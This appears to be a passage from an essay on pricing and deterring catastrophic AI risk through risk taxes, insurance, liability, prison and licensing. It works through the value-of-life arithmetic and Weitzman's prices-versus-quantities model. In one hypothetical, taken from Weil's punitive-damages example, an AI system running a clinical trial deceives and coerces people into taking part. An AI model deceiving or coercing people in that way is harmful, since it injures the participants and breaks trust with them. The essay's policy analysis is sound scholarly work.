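The method assumes that people agree on how much care is due, as they may about seat belts, but regulators' standards vary enormously. Cooter cites the economist Kip Viscusi's finding that the cost of each life saved ranged from $100,000 for a rule on unvented space heaters to $72bn for a 1987 standard on formaldehyde. Cooter hoped that a single figure for liability would make precautions more consistent, but somebody would have to choose which norm to base it on.

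AI developers have had little time to establish such norms. Suppose they agreed to spend $100m on a safety test before releasing a model. L is $1tn if the test reduces the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, but $100tn if it reduces the chance by only 1 in 1 million. Cooter's method avoids having to value the catastrophe, but it still requires an estimate of how much the test reduces the probability.

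### What a risk of extinction would cost

Governments value small risks in a similar way when they decide which safety measures to adopt. If people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, economists put the value of a statistical life at $10m. American agencies routinely use figures of about $10m, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). The current official figure for transport safety is $14.2m, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated).

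The United States has about 340 million people. At $10m per life, the loss of all their lives would come to $3,400tn, or about $4,830tn at $14.2m per life. The table shows these totals multiplied by the chance that a model kills everyone.

| Chance of extinction | Charge at $10m a life | Charge at $14.2m a life | Charge per American at $14.2m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $34tn | $48tn | $142,000 |
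| 1 in 1,000 | $3.4tn | $4.8tn | $14,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $340bn | $483bn | $1,420 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $34bn | $48bn | $142 |
| 1 in 1 million | $3.4bn | $4.8bn | $14 |

The charge for a 1 in 1,000 risk would be more than three times investors' valuation of Anthropic, which is about $1.4tn. No developer could raise that much, so the charge would work as a ban. A developer might well pay for a 1 in 100,000 risk, since the $48bn charge is less than half of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June 2026. If a developer could raise its entire value of $1.4tn, it could afford a risk of about 1 in 3,400.

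Calabresi and Melamed observed that a tax nobody would pay has the same effect as a prohibition. A risk charge would therefore stop the most dangerous models without a separate law against them, but a developer could still make its model safer and release it. The charge would also give the developer a strong reason to make the model safer, because halving a 1 in 10,000 risk would reduce the charge by about $241bn. Under liability alone, the same improvement would reduce the expected losses of a developer with $50bn to lose by only $2.5m.

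These charges are probably too low, because they cover only the risk to Americans. Including all eight billion people at the American figure would raise the charge for a 1 in 100,000 risk from $48bn to about $1.1tn. People in poorer countries would probably accept less money for the same risk, so a worldwide charge would fall between the two. The calculation also leaves out future generations, and people may want more compensation for a risk that would kill their children too.

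### What economists think it is worth paying

Jones asks how much the United States should spend to make extinction from AI less likely. If a life is valued at $10m, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. He compares this with the coronavirus pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's economic output to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

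The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main scenario, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. He calculates that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output a year, but in a third of the simulations it was zero.

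The best amount of safety spending would also be zero in the main scenario if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. But the charge for a 0.1% risk would be $3.4tn at Jones's value of life. The two results are compatible because his model assumes that AI will be developed anyway and calculates only how much to spend on safety. If safety spending achieves too little, the best amount is zero, but the expected harm is just as large. A charge would make the developer take that harm into account when deciding whether to go ahead.

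In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) found that, on the optimistic assumption that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, it would be worth developing only if an immediate, one-off risk of extinction was below 0.28%. They also calculated that if nobody could stop its development, people should be willing to give up at least 10% of their consumption every year to avoid the risk, even on the lowest estimates from AI experts.

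At their threshold, a 0.28% risk, the charge would be about $13.5tn at the official American value, which no developer could pay. Society might gain more than that from growth of 30% a year, but most of the gain would go to people other than the developer. A full charge could therefore stop a project that was worth the risk. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that if AI development benefits other people, the government should reward it with grants, tax credits or prizes instead of letting developers impose risks for free. This is a fair answer in principle, but somebody would then have to estimate the benefits as well as the risk.

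### Ways of collecting the charge

The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects this to lead to conflict over who pays. Legislators could choose among several schemes, some of which collect nothing until after an accident.

| Scheme | Who pays | When | Who estimates the risk |
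|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tax | The developer | Before training or release | The government |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer pays an insurer, which pays victims | Premiums before, claims after | The insurer |
| Pricing of pathogen research | The laboratory, out of its grant | Before the research | An insurer or a central body |
| Government insurance | The developer pays the government, which pays victims | Fees before training, claims after | Surveyed experts |
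| Shared liability | The developer, then its rivals | After a catastrophe | The companies themselves |
| Punitive damages for smaller accidents | The developer | After a smaller accident | A jury |

### A tax on risk

The simplest scheme is a tax that a developer pays before it trains or releases a model. Faivre and Cen point out that governments already know how to collect and audit taxes. In the United States, Congress can also pass a tax with a simple majority, while opponents can often block other laws that lack a larger majority. Faivre and Cen argue for taxing production when the harm is hard to reverse, such as harm from powerful models available to everyone without safeguards.

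It is less clear what to tax. Weil compares AI with climate change, where economists can estimate the damage from an extra ton of carbon dioxide and the government can tax each ton accordingly. It is much harder to estimate how much an AI company's particular decisions add to the risk. A government could tax the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure, but then a developer would pay the same whether or not it made its model safe. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes a similar fault in the fees that American nuclear operators paid for government cover. The fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so they gave operators no reason to run it more carefully.

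Faivre and Cen also warn that firms may treat a tax as a fee rather than a reason to change what they do. This is less of a problem for a risk charge, because a developer that pays the full cost of the risk is doing what the law intends. But if the charge is too low, developers might react like the parents in Haifa and feel entitled to impose a risk they haven't fully paid for.

### Compulsory insurance

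Under compulsory insurance, a developer could release a model only if it had found an insurer to cover the harm. The insurer would have good reason to estimate the risk carefully, because it would lose money if it charged too little and customers if it charged too much. Weil expects insurers to be more cautious than AI companies. He would let a developer go without a policy only if its investors put up enough money to cover the risk.

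Insurance can also make customers less careful, because somebody else will pay for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout describes how insurers limit it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, monitoring customers and charging safer ones less. Trout recommends requiring AI developers to insure specifically against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A developer could not satisfy the requirement by setting up its own insurer.

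Commercial insurers are reluctant to take on AI risks, especially catastrophic ones. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the usual conditions for insuring a risk, which include a probability and severity that can be assessed and a limit on the largest possible loss. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes government measures to bring insurers back.

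Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think insurers could offer AI policies worth billions of dollars by 2030 if they cooperate. One obstacle is that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single fault could lead to claims from many customers at once. For disasters that affect a whole society, such as a loss of control over AI, Trout and colleagues suggest other arrangements, including a mutual insurer for leading AI developers, government backing, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, argues that the members of a mutual would enforce safety standards and review one another's accidents because their own money would be at stake. Trout and Dattani work for a company that insures AI, so they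 have a commercial interest in the idea.

Insurance policies worth billions would make little difference to the largest risks. The developer in the earlier example has $50bn and could spend $1bn to halve a 1% chance of a $10tn catastrophe. Without insurance, the precaution reduces its expected liability by $0.25bn. A policy that covers a further $20bn, with a premium that reflects the risk, would raise the saving to $0.35bn, which is still less than the precaution costs, so the developer would not buy it.

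Insurance would do even less about extinction. No one would be left to make a claim, so an insurer would never have to pay one. It would therefore have no financial reason to charge for the risk, and competitors could undercut any insurer that did.

### Pricing dangerous pathogen research

In 2012, several research groups produced strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. They hoped to improve preparations for a pandemic, but critics feared that an accident or misuse would start one. The US government suspended funding for such work and commissioned a study of it. The study estimated the risk of an accident in numbers but could describe the benefits only in words.

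*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposed a way around this difficulty. Funders are used to comparing projects with uncertain benefits, so only the risk needs a price. Suppose a project needs $1m for staff and equipment and its risk is priced at $3m. The funder would treat it as a $4m project and approve it only if it looked better than other ways to spend $4m.

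They considered two ways to set the price. The law could require laboratories to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to estimate the risk accurately. Since a pandemic could bankrupt even the largest insurers, the law might have to cap what they pay. Or a central body could estimate the risk, convert it into money using the value of a statistical life, and charge the laboratory directly.

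The advantage of the direct charge is that nobody has to prove who caused the harm. When foot-and-mouth disease broke out around a British research site at Pirbright in 2007, poorly maintained drains were to blame, but prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent. The government, farmers and consumers bore the costs. Proof would be harder still if terrorists used information from a published paper. But Farquhar and colleagues worried that a central body would face pressure from interested parties, have to rely heavily on judgement, and lack an insurer's financial incentive to get the answer right.

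They also noticed that a risk charge could discourage laboratories from reporting accidents, because a report might raise the price of their next project. One of their solutions is to forbid insurers from raising premiums after an accident. An AI developer that expected to pay billions more after reporting a dangerous incident would also be tempted to keep quiet. But ignoring incidents when setting the charge would discard some of the best evidence about which developers are dangerous.

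### The government as insurer

Trout's 2024 proposal would make the government the insurer. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover the damage from a disaster. Officials would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts would estimate its probability in a regular survey. Some of these experts would work at the companies, since they know most about their own models.

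To encourage honest answers, the survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. The method pays more to experts whose estimates turn out to be more common than the group predicted. An expert who privately thinks the risk is high will probably expect more colleagues to agree than the group as a whole does, so her real opinion is the one she should expect to be more common than predicted. AI companies would still want low fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's answers when calculating its own fee.

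Trout acknowledges that the government could not pay for human extinction either. For that risk, the scheme would be a tax. It could still discourage dangerous training runs because developers would pay the fee beforehand. Trout also proposes spending some of the money on safety research.

### Charging after an accident

Friedman proposes making rival developers cover what the responsible one cannot pay. They would owe nothing until a catastrophe happened, so officials would not have to estimate its probability. Officials would only have to divide the bill according to how risky each company was, perhaps with a formula based on its computing power, model size and AI revenue. The companies would have to judge the probability themselves when deciding how closely to watch one another. If they formed a mutual to prepare for the bill, as Friedman suggests, their contributions would become a kind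 of risk charge. But a company could not lower its share under such a formula by testing its models better, and nobody could collect the money after human extinction.

Weil would charge for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer harm worth $100,000 each. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1tn catastrophe, an expected harm of $2bn, so it awards each victim an extra $20m in punitive damages. Weil's formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* increases these damages when the smaller accident was unlikely. If the clinical trial had only a one in ten chance of going wrong, they would total $20bn instead of $2bn. However, some catastrophes may happen without a smaller accident first,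 and a developer that expects no such accident has little reason to expect punitive damages. Weil accepts that his scheme would then deter too little, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. He would also require insurance, so that developers have to pay as soon as they release a potentially dangerous model.

### When experts disagree about the probability

Any scheme a legislature chooses requires someone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about it. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5%, and a tenth put it at 25% or more. Other experts think AI will never be capable of causing such an event.

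These estimates are for AI as a whole, but a charge depends on how much risk a single model adds. Suppose the total risk is 5% and comes equally from 500 models. Each model then adds a risk of about 1 in 10,000, and its charge at the official American value is $483bn. If the total risk is 0.05%, the charge falls to $4.8bn. A charge of $483bn would stop almost any release, while $4.8bn is less than a tenth of what Anthropic set out to raise from investors in November 2026.

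A survey of honest experts would not settle how much to charge. Suppose three experts put a model's risk at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million. The median is 1 in 10,000, which gives a charge of $483bn. The mean is about 1 in 300, which gives about $16tn. The mean is the right figure if the charge should equal the expected harm and the experts get equal weight. But nearly all of the charge would then come from the most worried expert's estimate, so a developer would have good reason to fight over who took part.

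The risk is harder to estimate for AI than for pathogens. Farquhar and colleagues could break a laboratory accident into steps and estimate each one from past accidents and models of how diseases spread, but they still described the results as highly uncertain. Nobody has comparable records of people permanently losing control of an AI system.

Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of the size of the risk, even if nobody states it. He adds that a jury will know more than a regulator, because it decides after the system has failed in a particular way. This helps only after an accident, but his general point is a good one, since a legislator who thinks a model has a 1 in 1 billion chance of causing a catastrophe has little reason to forbid it.

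A prohibition does not need such a precise estimate, because officials only have to decide that a model's risk is too high, whereas a charge requires them to estimate how high it is. This difference disappears for very dangerous models. One expert might put a model's risk at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 1,000, but no developer could pay the charge under either estimate. The exact figure matters most for models whose risk might be low enough for a developer to pay the charge.

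Even for those models, a charge based on a bad estimate can improve safety. Suppose a model's true risk is 1 in 10,000 but officials put it at 1 in 100,000, so they charge $48bn instead of $483bn. If the developer halves the risk and convinces officials that it has, it will save about $24bn. That is a tenth of what it should save, but thousands of times more than the $2.5m that a developer with $50bn would save under liability alone.

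The mistake is more harmful when the developer is deciding whether to release the model at all. A developer that expects to gain $200bn will pay $48bn and go ahead, although the expected harm to Americans is more than twice its gain. If officials make the opposite mistake and overestimate the risk tenfold, they may stop a model worth releasing. A risk charge therefore works better as a way to persuade developers to make a model safer than as a test of whether they should build it.

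Officials would also have to make developers pay. A charge of hundreds of billions of dollars would give a developer a strong reason to hide a training run or mislead the people estimating its risk. The law would have to forbid training or releasing a model without paying, and punish developers who did so. But a developer that cannot afford the charge probably cannot afford a larger fine for evading it, so even a system of prices may need some punishment other than fines.

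## Prison and other punishments that are not money

A fine can't deter a company that has no money left, but the threat of prison can still deter the people who run it. Economists nevertheless treat prison as a supplement to fines. A fine only transfers money, whereas the public has to pay to keep an offender in prison, and society loses the work he would have done.

*The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1982) concludes that courts should fine an offender as much as he can pay before adding prison time. Shavell gives the example of someone who has $30,000 and faces a $20,000 fine and two years in prison. The court could raise the fine to $30,000 and shorten the sentence until the new punishment was as bad for him as the old one. If that took a year off the sentence, the threat would deter just as many people, and the public would pay for one year of prison instead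 of two. A court can make this exchange whenever the offender can pay a larger fine.

Polinsky and Shavell's calculation implies that a rich offender who can pay a large enough fine should never go to prison, while a poor one who did the same thing might. Many people would find this unfair. The calculation leaves out fairness, as well as any condemnation that prison expresses and a fine does not. It also assumes that fines cost nothing to collect. Shavell accepts that a day or two in jail might deter a fairly wealthy person as effectively as a $10,000 fine, and cost less than collecting the money. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) mention that prison might also be justified because the legal maximum for fines may be too low, but this reason is weaker because a legislature can raise the maximum.

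### When a fine cannot be large enough

In his 1985 article on criminal law, Shavell wrote that whether someone can pay a fine large enough to deter him depends on his assets, his chance of escaping punishment and his gain from the act. Shavell later gave the example of a firm with $100,000 that could spend $10,000 to prevent $25,000 of pollution damage. If the firm has only a 5% chance of being punished, a fine of everything it owns costs it an expected $5,000, so it saves money by polluting. A fine would have to exceed $200,000 to deter it.

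Suppose that an AI developer with $50bn would gain $20bn by releasing a model that the law forbids it to release. If the chance of punishment is one half, any fine above $40bn will deter the developer, and it can pay that much. If the chance is one quarter, the fine must exceed $80bn. The developer would have only $70bn, including the gain, so no fine will deter it. The table shows how large the fine must be for different gains and chances of punishment.

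| Gain from the release | Most the state could collect | Punishment certain | Chance of 1 in 2 | Chance of 1 in 4 | Chance of 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn | $55bn | $5bn | $10bn | $20bn | $50bn |
| $20bn | $70bn | $20bn | $40bn | $80bn (unpayable) | $200bn (unpayable) |
| $100bn | $150bn | $100bn | $200bn (unpayable) | $400bn (unpayable) | $1,000bn (unpayable) |

None of these figures depends on how much harm the model might do, so the size of the harm alone does not justify prison. If the developer stands to gain only $5bn, or if regulators catch nearly everyone, a fine is enough.

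Harm matters in deciding whether prison is worth its cost, which is why Shavell lists expected harm as a factor. If a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10tn of damage, the expected harm is $1bn, far more than it costs to keep a few executives in prison.

Only some of the other factors favour prison for AI developers. A public release is almost impossible to hide, so regulators should catch nearly every developer that makes a forbidden one. Skipping a safety test, or training a forbidden model and using it only inside the company, is easier to hide. The gain from breaking the rules could be very large if the first developer to reach a new capability takes most of the market.

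How much a developer can pay depends on when the state fines it. After a catastrophe, its shares might be worthless. But if regulators discover a forbidden release before it does any harm, the company can sell new shares to pay the fine. An $80bn fine would be about 6% of Anthropic's $1.4tn valuation, and not much more than the $68.5bn it set out to raise in November 2026. A fine might therefore deter the most valuable developers even if regulators caught only one offender in four. The case for prison is stronger for smaller developers and for conduct that is easy to hide.

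### Whether a rich company fits Posner's theory

Posner thought that criminal law is mainly for people who are not affluent, because they often cannot pay damages large enough to deter them, while the prospect of paying damages deters most affluent people. He defended this difference in treatment as efficient. His reason also applies to a developer that has $50bn and has caused $10tn of damage, because the developer cannot pay the damages even though it is affluent.

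The developer still differs from a penniless burglar. A legislature can require a developer to insure against accidents, though only up to the amount insurers will cover. Posner pointed out that insurers generally will not cover deliberate wrongdoing, so compulsory insurance cannot make up for the burglar's poverty.

Posner also observed that when the state pays for a police force, offenders are more likely to be punished, so a smaller penalty is enough. For the developer with $50bn, raising the chance of punishment from a quarter to a half reduces the necessary fine from $80bn to $40bn, which it can pay. Hiring inspectors may therefore make prison unnecessary.

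Posner's theory could support light sentences for people who create catastrophic risks. In 1981, American federal courts sent first-degree murderers to prison for about 180 months, tax fraudsters for 38 and antitrust offenders for four. Posner argued that people demand far more compensation to accept the large risks of death that violent criminals create, so such differences are not class bias. He reasoned the same way about companies that break safety rules. Even if a violation is almost certain to kill someone, he thought, the people exposed to its many small risks may demand less in total than one person would demand to accept a large risk.

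This may be right for a factory that slightly endangers a town, but it is much less convincing when the risk falls on everyone. Even a 1 in 10,000 risk to all Americans would justify a charge of at least $340bn.

### Punishing employees as well as the company

Unlike the burglar, a company cannot go to prison. A chapter in Open Casebook, a collection of online legal textbooks, argues that criminal penalties therefore cannot deter companies any more than civil ones could, although criminal procedure has other advantages. American companies can be criminally liable for what their employees do at work. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) points out that this raises the question of how to divide liability between the company and the employees responsible.

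A company that pays for all the harm its employees cause already has good reason to make them careful. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, explain why it may not be able to. In their example, a careless employee has a 4% chance each year of causing a $500,000 accident. Taking care would cost him $2,000 and reduce the chance to 1%, which is worthwhile because the expected harm falls from $20,000 to $5,000. But the company cannot observe how careful he is, and the most it can do after an accident is refuse to pay his wages.

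To attract him, the company has to offer a wage that leaves him with an expected $30,000 after the cost of taking care. The table shows what he can expect to keep if he takes care and if he does not.

| | Takes care | Takes no care |
|---|---|---|
| The company withholds his wages after an accident | $30,000 | $31,030 |
| The state also fines him $100,000 | $30,000 | $28,000 |

The threat of losing his wages is not enough to make the employee careful, but the fine is. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can collect $100,000 from him that the company could not. The state can threaten to jail him if he does not pay, which gives him good reason to borrow from friends and relatives.

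The company also gains from the fine, because its expected damages fall by $15,000, while it has to pay the employee about $3,000 more a year to make up for the cost of care and the risk of a fine. If a fine of everything the employee owns would still not make him careful enough, Polinsky and Shavell would consider adding prison. They see no benefit in charging the company more than the amount of the harm, because it is already doing what it can to control him.

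This argument assumes that the company pays for the whole harm. A developer that cannot pay for a catastrophe may want its employees to take a risk that society would want them to avoid. It can then weaken the threat of personal punishment, for instance by promising to cover an executive's fines. Polinsky and Shavell would allow such promises as long as the company and the employee together are liable for the full harm. That condition fails for a catastrophe nobody can pay for, so there is a good argument for forbidding the promises in that situation.

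A company cannot serve an executive's prison sentence for him. Prison also has an advantage against people who own only part of the company, because they receive only part of its gain but serve their whole sentences. Suppose again that the developer has $50bn and would gain $20bn, and that the chance of punishment is one in four. The table shows three people whose only assets are shares in the company, assuming the state punishes them but not the company.

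| Share of the company | Gain from the release | Wealth before the release | Punishment must be worse than losing | Most the state could collect | Prison must be worse than losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20m | $50m | $80m | $70m | $10m |
| 1% | $200m | $500m | $800m | $700m | $100m |
| 20% | $4bn | $10bn | $16bn | $14bn | $2bn |

The owner of 0.1% would probably find even a fairly short prison sentence worse than losing another $10m. A longer one might deter the owner of 1%. There may be no sentence that would be as bad for the founder as losing $2bn. The company could also pay the two smaller owners to run the risk, and with $20bn at stake, it could afford to offer each a great deal.

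### Banning managers and closing companies

Besides prison, Shavell mentions punishments such as publishing offenders' names and confining them to their homes. He suggests comparing punishments that are not money by how much an offender dislikes each one for every dollar it costs society, and using the most effective first.

For AI executives, disqualification may work better than fines or prison. A court could ban someone from running or working for an AI developer at little cost to the public, and he could still do other useful work. A founder who wants to be the first to build a powerful system might mind this more than losing a fortune. The ban would also stop him from doing the same thing again, even if the threat of it had not deterred him. It would be a weaker threat to a manager about to retire.

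If the law required a licence to train or release powerful models, a regulator could stop a company's dangerous work directly by taking away its licence. A large technology company could carry on with its other business, while one that only developed AI might have to close. The regulator could suspend the licence for a few months after a minor offence and withdraw it permanently after a serious one.

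A court could go further and dissolve the company. This could deter a developer that a fine cannot, because it would destroy future profits that the state could never collect in cash. If a developer has $50bn but its shares are worth $1.4tn, a one in four chance of dissolution costs its owners an expected $350bn, many times the $20bn they would gain from the release. But a government that relied on the developer's models, or feared falling behind another country, might not carry out the threat, and the developer might well expect this.

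Dissolution also harms employees and customers who did nothing wrong, and a court cannot easily reverse it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Dissolving an AI developer could also increase the danger, because its models would outlast the company and its creditors might sell them to someone less careful.

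The legal scholars Hamdani and Klement argue that penalties harsh enough to destroy a professional firm might discourage its members from monitoring one another. A partner who looks for a colleague's misconduct and finds it may lose his own livelihood. A safety team might likewise be reluctant to investigate a suspicious training run if its findings could close the company. Hamdani and Klement think civil fines would deter misconduct better under some conditions.

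### Where the threat of prison falls short

Long sentences, even those shorter than a lifetime, frighten people less than their length suggests, because most people care less about what will happen to them in 20 years than about what will happen next year. Posner calculated that for someone who discounts the future at 10% a year, a 10-year sentence is only 6.1 times as bad as a one-year sentence. The bill that US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in 2026 to ban superintelligent AI includes a 20-year sentence, which is 8.5 times as bad as a one-year sentence at the same discount rate.

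By the same calculation, even a 50-year sentence is only 9.9 times as bad as a one-year sentence, so a one in ten chance of 50 years in prison would deter this person slightly less than the certainty of one year. If regulators catch few offenders, a legislature cannot make up for it by lengthening sentences.

Shavell adds that the beginning of a prison sentence may be the worst part, because of the humiliation of going to prison. Suppose the first year is twice as bad as the second. Then a one-year sentence that is certain deters more than a 50% chance of a two-year sentence. This probably applies to executives, who tend to have reputations to lose, so short sentences that are likely to be imposed should deter them more than long ones that are unlikely.

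Studies of ordinary crime support the same conclusion. Posner reports that raising the chance of punishment usually reduces crime more than raising its severity by the same percentage, although either change reduces crime by a smaller percentage than the increase in punishment. Shavell cites evidence that crime rose when police went on strike and that tax evasion fell when governments audited more people, but notes that some studies have found only small effects.

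This is indirect evidence about executives. A tax audit affects the taxpayer's own money, whereas an executive usually breaks the law on behalf of a company and with other people's help. Managers interviewed about corporate crime said they seldom thought about punishment when making ethical decisions. The prospect of going to prison might make them think about it more, but neither those interviews nor the studies of ordinary crime measured this.

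The threat of prison could also make offenders harder to catch. Prosecutors would need a developer's internal records and testimony from people who worked on the model, and those people might face prison themselves. If they destroyed evidence and reduced the chance of punishment from a half to a quarter, the fine needed to deter the developer with a $20bn gain would rise from $40bn to $80bn. The state might do better to promise leniency to the first insider who comes forward.

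Some people may go ahead whatever the punishment. One executive may expect a successful release to make him one of the richest people in the world. Another may believe that a less careful rival will release a similar model anyway, so obeying the law would protect nobody. Regulators can address the second executive's concern by enforcing the law against his rival too, but they may have no power over one abroad.

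Shavell argues that if deterrence were the only purpose of prison, the state should not imprison someone whom no sentence could have deterred, because it would bear the cost for nothing. When the risk is catastrophic, it is more important to stop such a person beforehand, by withdrawing their company's licence or getting a court order against releasing whatever poses the risk.

Prison costs least when the threat alone is enough and nobody has to go there. *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (Shavell, 1987) shows that courts with perfect information would never need to imprison anyone. Everyone whom the threat could deter would obey, and courts would not punish the rest. Real courts make mistakes, so some people will go to prison. Polinsky and Shavell would therefore imprison employees only if they took less care than the law required. Under strict liability, an engineer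 who had taken every reasonable precaution could still go to prison for an accident.

Even a rule based on care can make people too cautious if courts make mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell warn that employees may avoid worthwhile work altogether. An engineer might refuse to approve a model that would save lives, or might resign and leave the decision to someone less cautious. This danger is smaller when engineers know exactly what the law requires.

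## What to forbid when nobody knows which conduct is safe

A prison term for causing human extinction is as empty a threat as a fine, because no court would survive to impose either. A law to prevent extinction therefore has to apply to something developers do beforehand, such as training or releasing a model. Such a law creates a conduct offence, a crime that is complete when someone does the forbidden act, whether or not harm follows.

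Choosing which act to forbid is much harder for AI than for driving. Officials know that people should not drive drunk, but nobody knows exactly which models are safe to build.

### Crimes without a victim

Criminal law already contains many conduct offences. A man who shoots at someone and misses is guilty of an attempt, because he meant to kill. Few AI developers would mean to cause a catastrophe, so the law of attempts would rarely apply to them. Reckless endangerment, a crime in many American states, is a closer match. A person commits it by consciously exposing others to a serious risk of death or injury, such as by firing a gun in a crowded street.

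To convict someone of reckless endangerment, a prosecutor has to prove that the particular act was dangerous. Drink-driving laws remove that burden, so a driver over the limit is guilty even if he drove perfectly. McKinnon (2017) explains in *Endangering Humanity* that legislators set the limit by looking at how often drivers at different blood alcohol levels kill people, and then deciding how much risk is acceptable.

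Shavell explains why the law punishes people who have not yet hurt anyone. Car thieves, for instance, tend to have little money and usually escape, so punishing only successful crimes would deter too few people. Posner adds that punishing attempts raises the expected cost of the completed crime. But Shavell notes that someone caught at a very early stage of an attempt, or with only a pocket knife hidden on him, may go unpunished because the expected harm is too small. Lawmakers must also decide how early an AI law should apply. Applying it when someone buys computer chips would be too early, since most buyers are harmless, while waiting until public release may be too late for a model that can do damage from inside the laboratory.

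One reason not to punish all dangerous conduct is the number of cases courts would have to hear. Shavell thinks they would face perhaps a thousand times as many as they now hear in tort, because most dangerous acts harm nobody. The caseload matters little for AI, because only a few companies train the most powerful models.

### When officials know less than developers

Shavell's other reason for waiting until harm occurs is more troubling for AI. The less the state knows about the danger of an act, compared with the people doing it, the later he thinks the law should step in. If officials have no idea how likely anyone is to step on a live wire that a firm has left exposed, they cannot set a sensible penalty for leaving it there, but they can make the firm pay if somebody gets hurt. If officials know that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not, the state should step in earlier,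 by banning the insecticide or warning its users, because they will not fear a penalty for a harm they do not expect.

AI developers generally know more about their models than officials do, which suggests waiting before prohibiting anything. Cooter's information rule recommends a sanction when officials know how people should behave and a price when they know the harm. For the most advanced AI, officials may know neither, so the rule doesn't support a prohibition either. The hardest objection to answer is that a legislature may forbid the wrong thing if it cannot tell safe conduct from dangerous conduct.

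Waiting, however, only helps if somebody is left to learn from the harm. Other firms can cover their live wires after one causes an accident, but nobody could learn from human extinction. Shavell's rule also depends on who knows more, and developers may know little more than regulators about the most important risks. If a developer can't tell any better than the regulator whether its next model could escape human control, superior knowledge is no reason to leave the decision to the developer. A regulator who reads every company's incident reports may even know of dangers that one company has missed, as with the insecticide.

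McKinnon relies on an argument by the philosopher Henry Shue that people may sometimes ignore probabilities, as long as the chance of harm exceeds some minimum. He sets three conditions:

- The possible loss is massive.
- People understand how it would happen, and the circumstances that would bring it about are building up.
- Preventing it would not cost too much.

Climate change meets the second condition better than AI does. McKinnon herself lists AI among the dangers for which there is far less evidence or reliable theory. The United Nations panel's findings on loss of control fill only part of this gap.

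The condition about cost may be more useful to legislators, who can require cheap precautions without knowing exactly how dangerous a model is. Shavell thinks safety regulators already work roughly this way. They make hotels install sprinklers and mark fire exits because the benefits clearly justify the cost, but they don't normally regulate how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement.

### Weitzman's case for a limit

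In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether officials should fix the price of an activity or its quantity when they do not know what it costs a firm to comply. He offered a different reason to prefer a limit, which depends on how quickly harm rises.

Suppose a factory pollutes a river. Officials think the best amount of waste to remove is 10 tonnes, because at that point removing a little more would cost $10,000 a tonne and prevent $10,000 of harm a tonne. Each tonne costs $1,000 more to remove than the one before. But the true cost is equally likely to be $4,000 a tonne higher or lower than the officials estimate. They can order the factory to remove 10 tonnes, or charge it $10,000 for every tonne it leaves in the river. Under the order, it removes 10 tonnes whatever the cost. Under the charge, it removes 6 tonnes if its costs are high and 14 if they are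 low.

Whether this flexibility helps depends on how quickly the harm prevented by each further tonne falls. If it falls by $500 with each tonne removed, a factory with high costs saves $48,000 by removing 6 tonnes instead of 10 and does $44,000 of extra harm, so the charge is $4,000 better than the order. If it falls by $2,000 with each tonne, the extra harm is $56,000 and the charge is $8,000 worse. The charge is better or worse by the same amounts when the factory's costs are low.

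Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity, Δ, gives the same results:

Δ ≈ σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

Here σ² is the variance of the cost of another unit, $4,000 squared in the example, and measures how wrong officials may be about that cost. C″ is how fast the cost of another unit rises, or $1,000. B″ is how fast the benefit of another unit changes, which is −$500 in the first version of the example and −$2,000 in the second. Only the sum in brackets can be negative, so a limit is better when the benefit of another unit falls faster than its cost rises.

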